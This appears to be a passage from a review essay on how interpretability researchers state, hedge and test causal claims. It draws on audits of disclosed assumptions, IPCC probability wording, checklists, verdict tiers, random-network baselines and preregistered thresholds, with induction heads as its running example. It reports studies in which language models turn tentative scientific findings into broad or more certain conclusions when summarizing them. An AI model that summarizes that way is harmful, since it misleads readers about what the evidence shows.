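The study also gives each claim a confidence score from 1 to 5, which measures the annotator's confidence in its own classification. Readers could easily mistake this for the confidence of the paper's authors. The scores averaged 4.9 for claims with no gap and 4.0 for claims with a gap of two. The seven models hardly agreed on these scores, with an alpha of 0.11, so the scores are also a weak measure of how hard the claims were to classify.

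### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at a different gap, which concerns identification assumptions, the things that must be true for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. Suppose researchers overwrite the activations of a few attention heads, see the model's answer change as they expected, and conclude that the model normally produces the answer through these heads. This assumes that the overwriting didn't activate another route that is usually inactive. A large effect doesn't test the assumption, because such a route could produce a large effect too.

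Lin and Liu cite a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 without stating the assumptions it depended on. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that overwriting part of a model's activations can produce the expected change even when the model doesn't normally rely on that part. Lin and Liu argue that authors should state such assumptions at the start, as economists do when they make causal claims, instead of leaving others to discover them.

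Lin and Liu began with ten papers, which a single coder assessed. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None fully met Lin and Liu's standard for a test that could falsify its claim, and only three met it partly. Five papers treated a good score on some measure, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so partly. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

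Two people then independently coded a set of 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, and an abstract can't show which sections the main text contains. The figure of 0 out of 30 therefore says almost nothing about main texts, and the evidence about those comes from the first ten papers. Finding none in ten is compatible with a fairly high rate in the field. If a proportion *p* of all papers had such a section, a random sample of ten would contain none with probability

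$$(1-p)^{10}$$

which is still about 5% when *p* is 26%. The ten papers weren't a random sample either. Lin and Liu picked them to cover different methods, and they say plainly that the audit can't estimate how common the problem is.

The test also depends on a section title that interpretability papers don't traditionally use, so a paper can discuss its assumptions carefully and still fail. Whether authors disclose their assumptions anywhere matters more, but the two coders agreed on this for only 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders disagreed mainly about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations count as partial disclosure.

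Lin and Liu write that this ambiguity "strengthens rather than weakens" their recommendation, because a clear disclosure would have been easy to recognise. This argument has some merit, but if the coders had agreed that the papers disclosed nothing, that would also have supported the recommendation, so it is unclear what level of agreement could have counted against it.

Lin and Liu get at least one description wrong. They write that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* came from a one-layer model, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Lin and Liu also coded that paper as having no explicit statement of its assumptions. One of the assumptions they had in mind is that features can't be divided further, and Bricken and colleagues discussed this when they reported features splitting in larger autoencoders, so "partial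 discussion" would have been a fairer code. These mistakes don't change the count of dedicated sections, but they are a reason to check individual entries against Lin and Liu's released notes on each paper before relying on them.

Disagreement among coders is probably the best argument in these audits for explicit labels. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, all seven models assigned the same method type to a claim only 70% of the time, and Lin and Liu's coders often couldn't agree on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. An author can make the method type clear by writing the one word "correlational" beside a claim.

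Even so, a grading term has to mean the same thing to every reader, and "mechanistic", one of the three main terms in the 2022 grades, doesn't. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe four uses of the word in interpretability. The narrowest covers research that explains a model through its causal mechanisms, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to work from the community that grew up around AI safety and Chris Olah's circuits research, or to all interpretability research. They suggest that researchers outside that community have adopted the word partly because it attracts students and funding. Olsson and colleagues used "Strong, Mechanistic" in something like the narrowest sense, but a reader who knows the word as the name of a field could take it to mean little more than strong evidence from inside the model.

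### How people read words for probability

An honest confidence label doesn't help readers who misunderstand it. The best evidence on this comes from research on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which define terms such as "very likely" (a probability above 90%). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

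The survey also compared two ways of explaining the words. One group had the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates were closer to the official meanings and separated the terms better. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item about the study, reports that 27% of people understood the words as intended, and 40% did when the sentences included the numbers. These percentages are probably shares of estimates, not of people. Either way, most answers were outside the intended range even when the sentence stated it.

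A separate table of definitions seems to help only a little. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that readers departed from the official meanings even when they had the guidelines. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the benefit of providing the table as slight.

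These misreadings are partly due to the IPCC's definitions, which gave its most extreme terms narrower meanings than people normally do. Budescu and others also asked people what the four phrases meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to draw new boundaries between the terms. About 40% of the British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

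Budescu's research didn't involve interpretability papers, whose readers mostly know more about statistics than the general public does. But the IPCC's readers had official definitions to consult, and readers of "fairly speculative" or "pretty confident" have none. If they also interpret these phrases as closer to 50% than the author meant, they will trust weak claims too much and strong claims too little.

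The survey tested words for likelihood, not grades for evidence. Readers may misunderstand grades differently, by treating them as probabilities. The IPCC's own guidance says not to do this with its "confidence" scale. Yet *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, an article about standards of proof in science and law, suggests that "medium confidence" roughly means "more likely than not". If specialists can read a carefully defined term this way, readers of the 2022 paper could easily take "Medium, Correlational" to mean the claim is probably true.

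### What survives a summary

Many people learn of a research finding only through a summary, increasingly one written by a language model. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from science and medical journals. They looked for conclusions that applied to a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. One paper reported that a weekly drug, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

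In one test, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised them, 89 of its summaries did. Across different prompts, LLaMA, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek added 26 to 73 such cases per hundred. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in how often they drew broad conclusions.

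Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, which is not the same as being 4.85 times as likely to contain one. If half of the experts' summaries contained one, for example, about 83% of the models' would.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't study interpretability papers either, and their measure wouldn't transfer well. Interpretability researchers normally write in the present tense ("this head copies names"), so a change of tense would be weak evidence that a summary had broadened a claim. The loss of scope is more relevant. They noticed that the broader conclusions often still contained words like "may" and "suggests", so a summary can keep a paper's hedges and still lose the limits of its finding. "Induction heads may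 be responsible for most in-context learning" is suitably cautious but omits that the strongest evidence came from small attention-only models.

Models change the hedges too. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings. The models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases when asked only to paraphrase, and in 44% to 75% when asked to write in the style of a newspaper. Three of the five raised the certainty more often than they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. Tentative findings were most affected, with four models making between half and three-quarters of the least certain sentences sound more certain.

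Larger models didn't reliably do better. In the newspaper task, the rate fell from 75% to 56% between the smallest and largest Claude models tested, but it didn't improve across the GPT models. Telling models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the changes in paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases in certainty had been more common than decreases, but with these instructions the two were about equally common.

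All of these figures depend on another language model's judgement of which sentence sounds more certain. The team checked that model against 129 people, who agreed with one another only weakly. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the group's average view, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a human reader, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The same model judged that human journalists had changed the certainty of 24% of the findings, although the journalists were writing real articles and not following the same instructions.

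Machine learning authors may be dropping hedges before anyone summarises their work. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. Language models may have removed hedges while editing, or authors may have become less cautious on their own. Word counts can't show which happened, or whether the claims went beyond their evidence.

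These findings matter for the argument about modesty because a label is informative only if its author gets less credit for using it. If a summary omits the label, its readers give the author full credit for the bolder claim, yet the author, however sincere, can still point to the label if the claim fails. Later papers similarly cited the induction-heads result without its grades.

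## Turning stated confidence into conditions a claim can fail

Later papers could easily drop the grade "Medium, Correlational" because it appeared next to the claim about induction heads instead of being part of it. Several groups have proposed writing the conditions for failure into the claim itself, or having someone else judge whether the claim has failed. The proposals differ in how much freedom they leave an author with a disappointing result.

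Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, count a claim about a model's internals as falsifiable only if it has three things: a component with a stable causal role, predictable effects when researchers change that component, and clear criteria for success or failure. The main hypothesis of 2022, that induction heads contribute the majority of in-context learning in large models, falls short on all three. Heads show induction behaviour to varying degrees, so it is unclear which ones count as induction heads. The hypothesis implies that removing them should greatly damage in-context learning, but it doesn't specify which models or which method of removal. "Majority" suggests a threshold of one half, but it is unclear whether a lower figure would refute the hypothesis if other heads compensated for the removed ones.

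### Disclosure

The lightest proposals only require authors to write certain things down. Joshi and colleagues, who compared the wording of papers with their methods, also drew up a checklist of seven items. Here it is, filled in for the 2022 hypothesis:

| Item | Answer for the 2022 hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Estimand, the exact quantity of interest | The share of the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens that disappears without induction heads |
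| Type of evidence the method provides | Correlational, in large models |
| Type of evidence the claim requires | Interventional, since "contribute" is a causal word |
| Is the evidence strong enough for the claim? | No |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other heads that form at the same time could do the work |
| What the authors varied to test robustness | Model size, and the token positions used in the score |
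| Where the claim applies, and not beyond | The team's own models, up to 13 billion parameters |

An author who answers "no" to the fourth item must either strengthen the method or weaken the claim. The 2022 team could have written that induction heads and most in-context learning appear at the same time in large models. That claim would be safer, but it would leave out what the team suspected, which other researchers found worth testing. Joshi and colleagues say they don't mean to discourage exploratory work, and that a paper with narrow, well-bounded claims contributes more than one that overstates its evidence. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because the checklist has no place for a bold hypothesis openly labeled untested.

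It also has no place for a result that would count against the claim, so an author could fill in every item honestly without saying what would change their mind.

Lin and Liu go further with a five-part norm. Under it, authors state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list their identification assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they provide a test, analyze what would happen if it were false, or state what finding would count against it. They also discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

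They apply the norm to the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues described, which completes sentences such as "After Ana and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with the right name. The assumptions would be that the circuit includes every route the model uses for this task, that overwriting activations doesn't switch on another route, and that the difference between the model's scores for the two names captures the behaviour. For the induction-head hypothesis, one assumption would be that no other heads take over when researchers remove the induction heads. If other heads contributed much more after the removal, the assumption would be false and the experiment would understate the induction heads' share. A team that wrote down this assumption before the experiment could defend the hypothesis by citing compensation only if it had measured some.

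An author can meet the fourth requirement without running a test, by stating what would count against each assumption. Lin and Liu also consider three objections. Some researchers see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science, and Lin and Liu reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. Others find the norm premature, and they reply that it only requires papers to state assumptions their experiments already depend on. They concede that authors could fill the new section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

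Under the reply about engineering, an author could still avoid the norm by describing a causal finding in vaguer terms. Lin and Liu's first requirement forbids ambiguous wording, but readers already disagree about whether "encodes" is causal.

### Verdicts from outside

Authors who fill in a checklist still mark their own work. The Mechanistic Validity framework instead provides for a verdict on a claim, based on all the available evidence rather than one paper. Its page *Verdicts* defines five tiers:

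| Tier | Main requirements, each added to those above |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined object, a measurement and a prediction that could fail |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing equally many random components |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour largely alone, and removing it affects other behaviours much less |
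| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, which also holds on new prompts or in another model size |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Researchers can explain every component, and a new numerical prediction has come true |

The framework's developers prefer tiers to scores for two reasons. A score such as 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence has. Scoring one causal experiment 0.4 and five agreeing lines of evidence 0.8 would also suggest that they differ only in amount, when agreement between methods changes what the claim means. Both reasons are fair, but readers can't check tiers for calibration, whereas they could check Casper's probabilities.

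A claim can't make up for one weakness with strength elsewhere. If each kind of validity *i*, such as the reliability of the measurements, allows a claim to rise no higher than tier $c_i$, then

$$\text{tier} \leq \min_i c_i$$

In the 2022 grid, by contrast, the strongest argument set the summary grade. The framework also has two verdicts outside the tiers, "disconfirmed" for claims that the evidence contradicts and "underdetermined" for cases where rival accounts fit equally well. Its example of an underdetermined case is a circuit that completes code documentation, which may track variable names or copy from a fixed position. According to the page, nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish the two.

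Every verdict must also name the strongest and weakest evidence, the claim's scope, and what the claim would need to reach the next tier. These details are more useful than the tier itself because a critic can see from them which experiment to run.

The page places induction heads in tier 3 and calls them the strongest candidate for tier 4, citing their attention patterns, their weights, their sudden appearance in training, searches across models, and ablations. That evidence supports the claim that induction heads exist and copy, but not the bolder claim that they contribute the majority of in-context learning in large models. The bolder claim would probably stay in tier 1 because nobody has measured how much they contribute. A reader who sees only "induction heads: tier 3" could easily apply that rating to the bolder claim.

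Outside assessors can also rate claims too generously. The page puts Nanda's account of modular addition in tier 5, which allows no unexplained components, though Nanda conceded that some details of the network remained unclear.

### Testing explanations against chance

A statistical test leaves less to an assessor's judgement. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions involved. They had not corrected for making many comparisons, so some looked significant by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

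They recommend applying the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T \geq T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

One test compared probes on each language model with probes on 20 random copies of that model. In BERT, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia 160M, probes for the location of places beat the random copies by the final layers.

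With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer can therefore pass at the usual 5% level only if it beats every random copy, so some of the failures may be due to the small number of copies.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call this kind of check "a very low bar". For induction heads it would be lower still, since a random network has hardly any in-context learning to explain. Random heads in the same trained model make a better comparison, but even that test can show that an effect exists without showing that it is as large as claimed. In the earlier example, removing the induction heads shrank the model's fall in loss from 0.40 nats to 0.22. If a team also removed 99 random sets of heads and the fall never dropped below 0.36, the p-value would be 1/100. That would be strong evidence that induction heads matter more than random ones. But the model lost only 45%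 of its in-context learning, so the same experiment would count against the claim that induction heads explain the "majority" of it.

Researchers can also compare a circuit with an ideal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three such tests. A perfect circuit should do the task as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing behind that is related to the model's performance on the task, and it should have no unnecessary connections. For the first test, the circuit and the model should each do better on about half of the prompts:

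$$\left| P(\text{circuit does better}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

Two circuits that programmers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed the second and third tests, a circuit for code documentation passed only the third, and the other two, including the GPT-2 name circuit, passed none. The induction circuit continues repeated text, so its result isn't evidence about the share of in-context learning either.

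A circuit passes these tests unless the data show that it is imperfect. Suppose the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so that a circuit that outperforms the model on 40% of prompts is just acceptable. A circuit whose true rate is only 35% would outperform the model on about 7 of 20 prompts. The just-acceptable circuit would do that badly or worse about 42% of the time, so the bad circuit passes. With 1,000 prompts, the bad circuit would outperform the model on about 350 and clearly fail. An author could therefore pass by collecting little data, unless the test specifies the number of prompts.

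Shi and colleagues also offer more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The discovered circuits are far from random by this standard. However, the user sets the difficulty of the test by choosing which random circuits to compare against and how many of them the candidate must beat.

### Pass marks fixed in advance

A failure is hardest to explain away when the author chose the pass marks before seeing the results. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four pass marks in advance for an explanation of a two-layer transformer that reads strings of brackets and reports each bracket's type, its nesting depth, and whether the string is valid so far. McCann then applied them to the original network and to four others trained from different starting weights, with the same input and output layers.

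| What the test compares | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: average divergence between the explanation's answers and the network's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, failed | Three passed |
| Weights: largest average squared difference after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0, could not fail | 0.264–0.298, all failed |
| Causes: correlation between predicted and measured effects of changing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, could not fail | 0.52–0.69, all failed |
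| Importance: the same for the damage from removing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, could not fail | Same measurement as the row above |

The behaviour mark is extremely strict. It roughly means the network must give the right answer a probability of 99.990%, and the network gave it 99.983%. McCann reported this as a "near-miss" and traced it mostly to the nesting depth, where the network splits its probability between neighbouring values.

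The three successes in the original network are worth very little, as McCann openly says. The explanation was the trained network itself with labels attached to its parts, so its weights were bound to match. The other two marks became automatic after a change of method. McCann had planned to predict the effect of replacing an activation $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ from the slope of the loss $f$ at $x$. In five networks, the correlation between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to adding up the slopes along the whole path from $x$ to $\bar{x}$:

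$$f(\bar{x}) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + t(\bar{x} - x)\big)\cdot(\bar{x} - x)\,dt$$

The left side is the effect that McCann was trying to predict, so the two sides must agree apart from rounding errors. The pass mark stayed at 0.99, but it no longer tested anything in the original network. An author who sets a threshold in advance also has to decide in advance how to measure the result.

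McCann disclosed the switch, but the paper calls a different change, to the training penalty, the project's "one deviation" from the plan. It also reports using a tenth of the planned test samples and abandoning a hand-written explanation. The abstract says the findings were "validated" through the four-mark framework and mentions none of the failures.

Still, McCann credits the failures with three results, because the marks had made those failures "sharp instead of negotiable". The first is that the original prediction method is unreliable in fully trained networks. The second is that a more thorough search for matching weights still missed the mark by a factor of about 280. The third and most important is the hypothesis that separately trained networks compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's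 activations worse than a constant guess would, but after McCann rotated the activations, it worked nearly as well as on its own network. The same correction largely worked across nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters. The rotation hypothesis is a much more precise version of universality than the "analogous" features of 2020, and McCann reached it because the literal version had failed.

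The induction-head hypothesis could have pass marks too. The estimand would be

$$\text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{\text{fall in loss without the induction heads}}{\text{fall in loss in the intact model}}$$

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The share lost between tokens 50 and 500 when researchers ablate the 2% of heads that score highest for induction |
| Range of models | Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B and OPT-66B, on English web text |
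| Control | 99 random sets of equally many heads from the same layers |
| Threshold | More than 50% in each model |
| Failing result | 50% or less in any of the three |
| No verdict | An average loss of 10% or more from random heads, since ablation would then be doing too much general damage |

The token positions come from the 2022 paper, the 50% from the word "majority", and the 2% from Yin and Steinhardt's experiments. The choice of models, the 99 random sets and the 10% limit are invented for this example. A loss of 45% in any one model would now refute the claim, provided the control held.

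Critics can fairly call such numbers arbitrary. Ablating 5% of heads instead of 2% might raise a 45% loss to 60%. McCann gives reasons for the thresholds on behaviour and weights, but none for choosing a correlation of 0.99 over 0.95. A team can reduce the problem by fixing one threshold for the verdict and also reporting the result under others. For example, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) recalculated one measure after halving and doubling its thresholds for circuit size, and the measure moved only from 0.74 to 0.72.

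A more serious problem is that a narrow claim can pass while the interesting one goes untested. The rewritten claim could hold in all three models without providing any evidence about few-shot accuracy, which is what many readers thought the 2022 paper was about. The team would need a separate claim for that, with its own threshold.

Some interpretability researchers have begun to set criteria for their claims in advance. *Explanation Multiplicity* planned 18,480 variations of the analysis of the GPT-2 name circuit and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) worded its claims for both success and failure before measuring anything, and all three of its first-stage tests failed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of autoencoder features in Gemma, found the reverse of what it set out to support.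 *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and set aside three training runs, unexamined, for a later replication.

These papers all date from June to August 2026 and are hardly a representative sample. They are evidence only for advance registration, not for the checklist, the disclosure norm or the tiers. In at least some of them, the team itself kept the record of what came first, so readers have to trust its dates unless an outside party holds a copy. But the teams did publish failures and reversals that a looser plan would have let them reword.

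### Review that continues after publication

Evidence keeps changing after a verdict or pass mark is set. Lan and colleagues want published claims to be reviewed continuously, and propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and small criticisms at any time. Users would link each claim to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on, rather than to whole papers. If one of these proved false, the platform would mark the claim as dubious and alert everyone following it.

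For the induction-head hypothesis, one link would lead to the finding that the heads and in-context learning appear together in training, and another to the choice to measure in-context learning by falling loss. Anyone who cited the hypothesis for few-shot learning would see that it depended on a different measure. Software could also estimate how certain each claim is from the claims it depends on, but Lan and colleagues want people to treat those estimates only as suggestions.

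They warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor", and they illustrate this with an invented study in which researchers claim to have found the components a medical model uses to flag possible heart attacks. Auditors approve the study's data and baselines and reproduce its main plots, but then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". That probability can rise because unrelated words become less likely, even if the model's preference for "urgent" over "non urgent" hasn't changed. When the auditors measure that preference directly, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so the central claim fails.

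Lan and colleagues also respond to the objections that standards are premature or would stifle creativity. They want only minimal guidelines that the community could revise, and they think it should remove any arbitrary rules. Where a sensible threshold depends on the case, they would rather report a claim's uncertainty than impose a number. This protects exploratory work, but it also leaves researchers some of the freedom that a fixed threshold would remove.

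The platform had no active users when they described it, and they acknowledge that researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Much of that checking now happens in forum comments, where it is easy to miss. In one comment, a researcher reported that the GPT-2 name circuit did worse under causal scrubbing than the original paper's measure suggested.
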